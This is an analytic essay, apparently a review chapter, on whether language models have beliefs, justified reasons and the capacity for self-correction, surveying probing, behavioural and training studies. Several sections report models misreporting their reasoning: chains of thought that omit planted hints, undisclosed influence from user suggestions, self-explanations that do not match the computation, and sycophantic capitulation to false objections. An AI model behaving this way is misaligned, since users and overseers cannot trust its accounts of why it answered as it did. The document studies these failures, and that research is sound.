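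A powerful probe might also work out the answers itself instead of reading something the network has already computed. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a check for this, using probes that read answers to multiple-choice questions from the activity of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The best probe was right 88% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels was right only 28% of the time, so the good score depended on information already in the network. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's activity values, was right 32% of the time, so anyone who tried only that probe might have concluded that the information wasn't there.

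*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, July 2026) is the most direct test of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use). It used linear probes, with controls, on models that generate text one token at a time, as the usual chatbots do. It probed both the residual stream, which is the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and single attention heads (the "heads" of the title), which are small components within a layer that pass information from one token to another. The results for attention heads were particularly encouraging.

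Mendozza and Søgaard found that the large models did well on accuracy, since their activity strongly reflected whether a statement was true. To test use, they changed this activity along the directions their probes had found, a technique called steering, and the models' behaviour reliably changed. Coherence was only moderate. On uniformity, they found directions that stayed consistent across subjects when they trained the probes on varied data.

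The result on use is probably the most important of these, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, probes could read from a model's activity how expert its audience was, but steering along that direction didn't change the output the way steering other states did. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering suggests that models do use information about truth. So does Yang's *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), in which steering a model's internal estimate of whether its answer was right affected whether it took the answer back.

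Still, a direction can change a model's behaviour without playing the role of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether a model generally gets better at its tasks when its supposed beliefs shift from false to true. Steering a model along a direction for "sounds like an encyclopaedia" would also change its output, but it wouldn't make the model better at choosing medicines.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that whether a representation looks uniform across subjects depends partly on the method. Training a probe on cities, medicines and sport together favors a direction that works on all three. Finding one shows that a common direction exists, but it doesn't show that the network relies on that direction for subjects the probe wasn't trained on, which is where researchers would most want to use it.

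Mendozza and Søgaard tested coherence with calibrated probes. If a calibrated probe gives 0.8 to a large group of claims, about 80% of them are true, but the model's own confidence in them could be quite different. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a stock forecaster who takes all his tips from an uncle. The uncle is reliably wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of each tip and does very well. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's views but don't match them, and the uncle still buys the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe can extract good probabilities from a network that never uses them. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats such numbers as estimates of how well a model's representations support a claim, not as direct observations of the model's degrees of belief.

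Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard accounts of belief, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causes and effects, and the minimal version requires only a modest set of these connections. Their conclusion seems a fair reading of the evidence. It is an answer to sceptics who say that nothing inside a language model distinguishes true claims from false ones, but it won't satisfy anyone who thinks belief requires more than minimal functionalism does.

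### Belief or mere acceptance?

Friedman and Duede don't object to probes as such, but they think findings about a network's insides can't settle what it believes until researchers have studied its behaviour in many different settings.

One of their reasons is that researchers tend to find the concepts they were already looking for. In work on Othello-GPT, probes gave very different results depending on whether the experimenters labelled the squares as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent. The choice of label could matter for truth too, since "reasonable" would fit nearly the same sentences as "true".

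Their main objection uses philosophers' distinction between believing a claim and accepting it. In Michael Bratman's sense, to accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. Suppose a pharmacist has no records for a customer who needs an antibiotic. She may proceed as if he is allergic to penicillin and suggest something else. She doesn't believe that he is allergic, and she would decline an even bet on it. Her acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas a belief should depend only on the evidence.

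Acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, or come close, because it guides action, can occur on any subject, and has to fit reasonably well with the other things the person accepts. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell acceptance from belief. Distinguishing the two requires varying the stakes and the evidence separately and seeing how behaviour changes. Friedman and Duede also mention that a mind may be fragmented, with different beliefs active in different contexts. A probe trained on one kind of prompt could easily miss that.

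A representationalist might reply that the same experiment could be run by probing the model's internal states under high and low stakes. That would be worth doing, though Friedman and Duede say that designing the right data for it would be a research project in itself. But a representationalist who makes this reply concedes a good deal, because somebody first has to know which changes in stakes and evidence ought to matter, and that knowledge comes from studying how believers behave.

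### Sixteen questions about one patient

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the most thorough behavioural test so far. Smolin and Wilder test whether a single number, a degree of belief, is enough to predict what a model will do when someone asks it the same uncertain question in many ways. They don't look inside the network.

There were three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the medical cases, the model reads a real patient's details from an American health survey, such as age, sex, body mass index and history of heart disease, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, which come from a party game where most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, the model reads the transcript of a game up to some point, as one player saw it, and the unknown is whether a particular opponent is a werewolf.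 The remaining cases describe social science experiments, and the unknown is which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

For every case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 responses, each in a separate conversation. Three asked how likely the event was: once as a number, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and once as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in three framings, with four versions of each:

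- Act if the probability is at least some threshold.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins a stated number of points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't.
- Decide, given that missing a real case is some number of times as costly as a false alarm.

A threshold of one third, a bet that wins two points or loses one, and a missed case that counts twice as much as a false alarm should all lead to the same choice, at least for someone who only wants the best average result. The other thresholds were 20%, 10% and 5%, with correspondingly longer odds.

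Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each model has one degree of belief, z, about each case. It lies between 0 and 1, and nobody observes it directly. Two further assumptions make the idea testable. Once z is known, one response should tell you nothing more about another. And a higher z should always make the model more likely to act, because without some such restriction a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour whatever. For the decisions with a stated threshold τ, or a bet or cost that implies one, they also tried a formula that covers all three framings:

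logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit z − logit τ]

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so the logit of 0.6 is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The constant α measures the model's general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold.

If α = 0, β = 3 and z = 0.6, values chosen only for illustration, the odds for the belief are 1.5. A threshold of one third has odds of 0.5, so the belief's odds are three times the threshold's. Raising that ratio to the power β gives odds of acting of 3³, or 27 to 1, and a chance of acting of 27/28, about 0.96. If the belief stays at 0.6 but the threshold rises to 0.75, the threshold's odds become 3, twice the belief's. The odds of acting fall to (1/2)³, or 1 to 8, and the chance falls to 1/9, about 0.11. The experiment itself used no threshold above one third.

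With β = 1, the chances would have been 0.75 and 0.33. The model would still tend to choose in line with its belief, but its choices would be much harder to predict. If β were 0, its belief would not affect its choices.

### How well one number predicts

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model on most of the cases, then tested it on patients, games and experiments not used in the fitting. For each new case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, estimating z from the decisions and predicting the likelihood answers.

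The predictions were scored in two ways. Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. R² is the share of the variation in the responses that the predictions account for, compared with always guessing the average. For the most capable of the nine language models tested, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and R² between about 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and results broadly improved with general capability. Small models were more likely to act when z was higher, but the relationship was loose. Strong models nearly always acted when z passed a threshold and rarely did otherwise.

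Smolin and Wilder also gave each model two hidden numbers instead of one, in case its responses reflected a second attitude besides belief. In a separate test, they allowed more complicated curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. This matters because a good fit would have shown very little if it had depended on that extra flexibility.

In a harder test of the formula with τ, Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third, for example predicting bets from thresholds and costs. They also fitted it on two subjects and predicted the remaining one, and then did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate, with R² between about 0.6 and 0.8. A formula fitted to choices about kidney patients and Werewolf also predicted choices about social science forecasts, which is hard to explain if the responses are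 just habits attached to particular wordings.

Asking models directly for a probability worked well. For the best models, the probability stated in reply to one question had over 90% of the predictive success of all the other responses combined. Psychologists and economists have long worried that people's stated probabilities don't match their choices, and in weaker language models the two matched poorly. Those models also tended to act only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

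This result bears on Friedman and Duede's objection. The bets and costs change the stakes but not the facts about the patient, and a single z accounts for most of the responses across all the bets and costs. If a model merely accepted that a patient was ill whenever the stakes of a missed diagnosis were high, its stated probability would predict its decisions poorly. So the result favours belief over acceptance, at least in these problems and for the strong models.

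The 16 responses also agreed well enough for one number to summarise them, even though every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer and each response therefore followed a freshly generated line of thought. This eases the worry that a model has no settled view because it picks tokens partly at random. Smolin and Wilder looked at this more closely with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They generated five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability five times after each one. The reasoning already in an instance's context accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a given case. An observer could still predict one instance's decisions from another's responses, but usually did better with responses from the same instance. On this evidence, there is some reason to count both the network and the instance as the believer, because the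 network supplies a shared starting point and each instance moves away from it as it reasons.

In another behavioural study, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of invented profiles that differed in graded attributes. A statistical model fitted to a system's earlier choices predicted its later ones well. This does not establish whether the attribute the system named as most important was the one that drove its choice.

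### What a sceptic can still deny

Smolin and Wilder make a claim about prediction, and they say that someone could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. For an interpretationist, believing something is mostly a matter of being predictable in this way, so the results come close to answering the question for strong models on such problems. A representationalist will want to know what inside the network corresponds to z, which the experiment doesn't show. But it does give researchers who work with probes a sense of what to look for, namely a state that tracks z from case to case and doesn't change when the bet does.

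A sceptic might also point out that a spreadsheet could pass part of the test. If it had a formula that turned age and medical history into a risk score, and a threshold for that score, its choices would be perfectly consistent, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. One reply is that the spreadsheet couldn't also read a Werewolf transcript and work out who was lying. This reply has some force, because interpretationists have always said that breadth separates real believers from phones that "think" they are in the car park. But yes-or-no questions on three subjects cover only a small part of what a believer deals with.

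The objection about goals also remains. In most of the decisions, the prompt gave the model its goal as a threshold, a payoff or a cost. The experiment shows that strong models can combine an estimate with somebody else's aim, but it provides little evidence that they have aims of their own. Anyone who thinks that belief requires desire can still say that the models lack desire.

The method also doesn't require z to be right. A model would fit the formula perfectly if it gave healthy patients a high z, then screened them, bet that they were ill and described them as likely to be ill. In one way that is a strength, because it lets the method help distinguish a mistake from a stray error. The report on verapamil and Paxlovid would look much more like a mistake if the same model also bet that the drugs were safe together and left the warning out of a treatment plan.

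The model read each case and answered once, and then the conversation ended. This is the limitation that matters most for holding a speaker to its claims. The model's estimate did vary with the evidence, in that sicker-looking patients could get a higher z, but nobody gave a model new test results after it had answered, or told it that it was wrong. Changing the stakes tested one half of Friedman and Duede's contrast, but the other half, responsiveness to evidence within a conversation, remained untested. Smolin and Wilder call moving beyond single decisions an important next step.

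### Putting a belief in

If beliefs guide behaviour widely, giving a model a new belief should change behaviour that the training didn't cover. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this using Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, the rules they live by, how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events.

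The experimenters chose three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each of the six beliefs, they had GPT-4o write about 340 short reactions that someone with that belief might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. They then trained ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on one belief at a time. The models had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights).

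To test how far the effects of the training had spread, Wu and colleagues used a clinician-written questionnaire that describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one per belief. They took a model's choice to be the reply to which it assigned the highest average probability per token, without having it write an answer. On the kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, models chose any given belief about 17% of the time before training, as expected by chance. After training, they chose the trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time.

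The experiment addressed several more mundane explanations. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same events didn't reproduce the pattern. Similar wording didn't explain it either, since even the test replies least like the training text shifted by 15 points. General gloominess or cheerfulness explained only part of the change. When a model trained on a negative belief picked a negative reply, it picked the one expressing that belief more often than an even split among the three negative replies would predict. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians often confused those two as well.

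Wu and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary factual questions, with "I don't know" as one of the possible answers. Models trained to react as if they were incapable chose that option 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite belief. Without that option, both versions got about the same number right, so the "incapable" version hadn't lost the knowledge. On questions that both could answer, it still chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the other version. It was also more likely to give up after being told that an answer was wrong. None of this behavior was in the training data, which contained no factual questions.

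Training a belief into a model can change behaviour that wasn't trained, but the effects were inconsistent. Models trained on the "worthless" belief less often stated a need of their own, as Beck's theory predicts. The "unlovable" belief had no clear effect of its own on behaviour. Several other measures changed with the general tone of the training, regardless of the belief, and one changed in the opposite direction to the prediction. In training, the model played an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues dropped that role, the shift on the questionnaire shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size.

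Two findings make the trained state look less like a human belief about oneself. Models trained on the idea that they were incapable changed their judgements of other people by similar amounts, including a character named Jordan who never appeared in the training. Someone who thinks "I can't do anything right" doesn't usually think the same of everybody else. The models also favoured the trained replies largely regardless of the situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted how probable each reply was after a neutral opening, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief. Much of the questionnaire result may therefore reflect a general preference for certain sentences. That preference is less likely to explain the effect on "I don't know", because that task had nothing to do with those sentences.

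Wu and colleagues use "belief" to mean only that a model's responses fit together in the way Beck's theory describes, and they don't claim that the models experience anything. Their experiment shows that training can give a model something like a patient's belief that they are incapable. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the patient and therapist examine the evidence against that belief in the hope of weakening it. Wu and colleagues didn't test long conversations or how the models respond to contrary evidence, so their experiment doesn't show whether evidence could change the belief in a model.

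## Can a language model have good reasons for what it says?

Justification is what makes a belief or claim reasonable to hold. A therapist is asking about it when a patient claims to be incapable and the therapist asks for evidence. A justified claim can be false. A pharmacist who relies on software with an excellent record has a good reason for her answer even when the software is wrong, whereas a customer who guesses correctly has none. Other people can test a claim against the speaker's reasons only if the speaker has some, and philosophers disagree about what having a reason requires.

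### A model that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a model answers questions about drug interactions and 95% of its answers are true. According to Alvin Goldman's theory of reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing and remembering are such processes, so a child who sees a dog is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. If the model's answers express beliefs, reliabilism counts all those beliefs as justified, even the false ones, because the same reliable process produced them. If the model has no beliefs, the theory doesn't strictly apply, but someone who knows the model's record still has a reason to accept its answers.

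The 95% figure may average over very different accuracy rates. Suppose nine questions in ten concern common pairs of drugs, which the model gets right 99% of the time, and the rest concern rare pairs, which it gets right 59% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. An answer about a rare pair comes from a reliable process if we describe the process as "answering questions about drugs", but from a poor one if we describe it as "answering questions about rare pairs". Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right description the generality problem, and reliabilists face it with people too.

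On reflective accounts, a believer must also have access to the reasons for a belief and be able to assess them. Laurence BonJour defended this idea with the example of a man who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is. His clairvoyance leads him to believe that the US president is in New York. He is right, yet it seems unreasonable of him to believe it. The 95% model may be in the same position. If it can't tell whether its answer about verapamil rests on a known interaction or on the way drug leaflets usually sound, the answer isn't justified on a reflective account, however good the model's record is.

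### Passing on knowledge without grounds for it

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, combines the two accounts. A community needs reliable ways to pass knowledge on, but somebody has to understand the reasons for that knowledge to establish it. Builders can use Pythagoras's theorem without following the proof because other people have followed it. Hila borrows Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes, and reflective knowledge, whose holder can also justify relying on those processes.

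Hila credits language models with something like animal knowledge, since they generalise well from what they have learned, but denies them reflective knowledge for two reasons. They learn from samples that people control and, in Hila's view, can't evaluate evidence for themselves. They also can't represent how they came to know what they know, so they have no access to what makes that knowledge well founded. A model therefore passes on what people have already reasoned out, and if its training text were full of bad reasoning, it would pass that on too. Better tools for explaining a model's answers wouldn't change this, because they would help people evaluate the model without giving it grounds of its own.

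One reply is that people often can't justify what they know either. The pharmacist may be able to explain that Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, but for thousands of other pairs of drugs she could only point to the software. Hila accepts that people can meet the reflective standard for only a fraction of their knowledge. Their duty is to meet it in their own field and to check that their sources are reliable in other fields.

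This answer lets the pharmacist count as having good reasons, since she can say why she trusts the software, but it also makes it easier for a model to qualify. A chatbot that looks up a pair of drugs can name the database and give grounds for trusting it. Hila would presumably say that the chatbot is only producing text about grounds, but that claim needs evidence. Hila's claim that models can't evaluate evidence, which rests partly on their hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), needs evidence too. A model that checked a new proof line by line would be doing more than passing on other people's conclusions.

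Hila also allows that people cannot learn by introspection how their eyes and brains produce colours, but can gain reflective knowledge of it through research. A model might likewise learn from its past results where its answers are weak. It matters more whether a model's account of its grounds is accurate.

### The reasons a model gives and the reasons it acts on

Freedman and Toni predicted models' choices between invented profiles and also checked whether the models' stated reasons matched what decided each choice. In a typical problem, a model had to choose which of two drugs would do more for a patient over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither was better in every respect. The model picked a drug and said which attribute had mattered most. Other problems were about policies and software. Freedman and Toni tested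 four families of models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each in a "thinking" and a "non-thinking" setting.

They used a model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and then tried to predict its choices on 100 new ones. The formula was:

logit Pr(A) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Here d₁ to d₄ are the numbers of levels by which option A beats option B on the four attributes, from −2 to 2, and β₁ to β₄ are the weights. In an invented example, a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5, safety 1 and adherence 0.4, and β₀ is 0. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on adherence, one level worse on safety, and equal on durability. The sum is 1.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.3, which gives a 79% chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes most in A's favour, so it counts as the driver of the choice. If the model picks A and names adherence as its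 reason, the stated reason doesn't match the driver.

The formula predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. The same model did no better (61.3%) when asked, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was. The models weren't naming attributes at random, though. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

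The 61% figure probably understates how accurate the models' reports are. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that best supports the predicted choice. When the prediction is wrong, a model that names a point in favour of its actual choice will almost always count as a mismatch. If every wrong prediction produced a mismatch, the reports would match the driver in about 76% of correctly predicted choices. Some of the remaining mismatches were near ties. When Freedman and Toni instead defined the driver by the actual choice, the reports disagreed with it 42% of the time where the top two attributes were closest in importance, and 11% of the time where one was clearly ahead.

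They also took 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the driver, removed one or the other from the problem, and asked the model again. Removing the driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. So the formula was often a better guide than the model to what mattered, although the model's answer still carried some information. All of these results come from artificial choices with a handful of attributes.

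Many chatbots write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions these steps must meet to count as a record of how the chatbot reached its answer. The answer must actually depend on the steps, and the steps must include every critical influence on it, though not every calculation. They also ask for sound reasoning, but less strictly, because a faithful account has to include any bad reasoning the chatbot used.

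A model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer. A model may miscalculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change, so something other than the written steps produced the answer. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found that it combined a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size with a more exact calculation. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another experiment, researchers put an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

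Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that tests with planted hints can exaggerate the problem. Written reasoning also tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, according to work that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews. A model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so it can get the answer right even if the reasoning it writes is inaccurate. But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how unfaithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. A model could therefore meet a reliabilist's standard while giving a poor account of its grounds.

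### Did the user's suggestion matter?

Suppose the customer asks, "Verapamil and Paxlovid are fine together, aren't they?" and the chatbot agrees. The customer has a second opinion if the chatbot would have said so anyway, but has learned nothing about the drugs if it agreed only because of the suggestion. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models, including GPT-5.5, disclose when a suggestion has changed their answer.

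Zhou and colleagues asked a model trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, and added a user's suggested answer to each. The model had to end its reply by naming any supplied information it had relied on. They also asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had gone along with it but gave that answer at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model gave the same answer at least three times without it, or hadn't gone along with it at all. They left out the cases in between.

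Nine of the eleven models disclosed only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that influenced them. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. A fair score averages the share of influential suggestions that a model discloses and the share of the others that it correctly leaves out. GPT-5 mini scored (0.71 + 0.35)/2 = 0.53, barely above the 0.50 that a model would get by always or never crediting the user. The best model scored 0.66.

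Zhou and colleagues raised scores considerably by training four smaller models on their own answers, with only the closing statement rewritten to agree with the test result. Qwen3-8B's score on new questions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Training the same model to report the influence in its written reasoning brought the score for that reasoning to 0.74, but the score for the final answer, which is the part users see, stayed at 0.50.

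Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models look inward. A model could learn to predict when suggestions sway it by using only the question and the suggestion. They point out that social psychologists have similarly described people as inferring the causes of their own behaviour. This weakens Hila's contrast, because a person's account of their grounds may also be partly inferred. The experiment used short factual questions, and its test wouldn't detect a suggestion that strengthened an answer without changing it.

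Self-critical explanations don't show that a model is accurate either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to judge the age of a text's author and later to explain their errors. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six in the main test.

How much a false account of the model's reasoning matters depends on what the user wants from it. Carrying the one shows that 36 plus 59 is 95, even if the model added the numbers another way, because anyone can check the sum. For a customer who can't check a claim about enzymes, the stated reason is useful mainly as a sign of what the model based its answer on. If the model actually agreed because the customer sounded sure, the customer can't tell that from a correct-looking sentence about enzymes.

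### Why scoring rewards guessing

A speaker who can assess their reasons for a claim can notice when they have none and say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers train and test models in ways that discourage such admissions. They asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

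Such errors begin in pretraining. To produce only true statements, a model would need to be able to tell them from false ones, and it may have no way to do this for a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a mathematical argument that pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. Later training could teach a model not to answer when it is unsure. But many tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

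Suppose a model has 0.6 confidence in an answer and is right 60% of the time in such cases. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or abstaining scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the average for guessing falls to 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to say that it doesn't know. With a penalty of k points, guessing scores better than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above k/(1 + k), which is 0.75 when k is 3. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining.

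In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala recommends this kind of scoring and says current methods destroy calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI accepts in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that no model will ever answer everything correctly, because some questions have no available answer. But it argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can abstain.

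A penalty for wrong answers should help on both accounts of justification. If the model's confidence is any guide to the truth, withholding low-confidence answers makes the rest more reliable. To decide which answers to withhold, the model also has to use some estimate of how well supported each one is, which is a small part of what reflective accounts require. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment adjusted their decisions to a stated threshold or penalty, so they seem able to follow such a rule when a prompt states it.

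But a probability isn't a reason, since a model might correctly put its chance of being right at 0.6 without being able to explain what evidence is missing. The penalty also doesn't prevent confident errors. A model that gives a probability of 0.95 to the false claim that verapamil and Paxlovid are safe together will still make the claim. And if a test marks only the final answer, a model gains nothing by accurately explaining how it got there, which may partly explain why the reasons models state are so unreliable.

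### Telling a belief from a fact

Assessing the grounds for a claim also means distinguishing the claim from the fact that somebody believes it. If a customer says "I believe these drugs are safe together" and is wrong about the drugs, it is still true that they believe it. Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues used 13,000 questions to test whether 24 models could make this distinction. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. Instead of answering "10%", the model explains that this is a myth.

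According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, compared with 38.6% for older models. But the newer models were only 1.6% less accurate with other people's false beliefs ("Mary believes that...") than with their true ones. They can evidently represent a false belief as a belief, so something else must explain their trouble with the user's false beliefs.

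In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". Half the claims were true and half false, but the right answer was always yes. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false.

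Nguyen and Salim think the models often check whether X is true when the question is whether the user believes it. When the models checked the facts in their written reasoning, they were right about 25.1% of the false claims, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. The difference could have been a coincidence of wording, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models were right about 48.3% of the false claims on average. Telling them not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%.

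A one-sentence instruction wouldn't have helped so much if the models had no grasp of the difference between a belief and a fact. The result also fits the way companies want chatbots to behave, since a user with a false belief about medicines usually needs a correction. But Nguyen and Salim tested only single exchanges and no closed frontier models. Even with the instruction, the models failed to confirm about a fifth of the false beliefs.

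## Do language models correct themselves when they are wrong?

A pharmacist who admits she was wrong about verapamil has usually changed her mind, and she will probably give the next customer a different answer. A chatbot can make the same admission when neither is true. Its next response depends on the text of the conversation, any notes the product has stored about the user, and the network's weights, and a correction can change one of these without changing the others.

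### Three kinds of correction

Within a conversation, anyone can correct a model by typing an objection. The objection and the model's admission of error both stay in the context, and each can make the model more likely to warn about the two drugs if they come up again. But the false answer also stays in the context.

A user can often ask a product with stored memory to save a note for later conversations saying that verapamil and Paxlovid interact. An apology from the model doesn't by itself create the note. The model may use the note or fail to use it, and a user who is wrong about the drugs can just as easily store a false one.

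Users can't correct a model's weights unless they run an open-weight model. A company can retrain the model or edit it, which means adjusting selected weights to change what it says about a particular fact. When a model admits an error, its weights don't change, but users can still press the company to act. This worked in April 2025 because people at OpenAI read users' complaints. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that month after widespread complaints that it agreed with users who were obviously wrong.

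Those users were complaining about what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. Sharma and colleagues traced it partly to post-training, because the people who rank competing answers often prefer the one that agrees with them. Sycophancy seriously undermines correction within a conversation, which is the only kind of correction every user can bring about. If any user can get a model to concede, its concession is weak evidence that it has corrected a mistake, and the same is true of chatbots' apologies.

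### How far should an objection move a model?

Suppose a model holds its answer about the drugs with a degree of belief of 0.8, and the customer objects. How much the objection should count depends on how much likelier it was if the answer was wrong. Bayes's theorem gives the rule in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this objection if the answer is right ÷ chance of it if the answer is wrong)

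Some users ask "are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, so the question from them is not evidence that the answer is wrong. A model whose degree of belief in its answer was 0.8 should stay at 0.8.

Another user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If the model's degree of belief in each of 100 answers is 0.8, about 80 are right and 20 are wrong, so this user objects to 16 right answers and 12 wrong ones. After an objection, the model should therefore lower its degree of belief to 16/28, or about 0.57. If the user instead pastes in a warning that is eight times more likely to exist if the answer is wrong than if it is right, the odds that the answer is right should fall from 4 to 1 to 1 to 2, which is a degree of belief of about 0.33.

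By this standard, a model can take an objection seriously and still keep its answer. At 0.57 it should sound less sure, and look the drugs up if it can, but its answer is still more likely right than wrong. Repeating the objection more forcefully adds no evidence unless the user has checked again. A model that counted the same objection twice would go from 0.57 to 0.31 and drop an answer that was probably right. A justified fall to 0.33 would mean the answer is probably wrong, but that identifies a better answer only when the question is yes-or-no.

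### Which part of a user's reply changes the answer?

Early experiments suggested that models fell far short of this standard. In 2023 Laban and colleagues found that asking a model whether it was sure made it change answers and lowered its accuracy. The same year, Huang and colleagues found that models rarely improved their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. Companies have since replaced the models tested, but the questions the experiments raised are still open.

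Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated two things that a user's reply can contain, a stance towards the model's answer and an alternative answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several different ways from the same first answer:

| User's next message | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers made wrong (of 119) |
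|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, without offering another | 12 | 71 |
| Names the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| Names a false answer | 1 | 77 |

An objection that carried no information about the question halved the model's accuracy, from about 60% to 30%. The model gave up most of its right answers and corrected few of its wrong ones. When the user named an answer, the model adopted a false one almost as often as a true one (65% versus 70% of the time). A model would behave this way if it treated whatever the user said as nearly conclusive.

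Phi-4, a somewhat larger model, was much more selective about changing its answers. When the user said it was wrong and suggested an answer, it switched from wrong to right on 50 of the 200 questions and from right to wrong on only 8. It seems to have recognised many correct answers that it hadn't produced itself.

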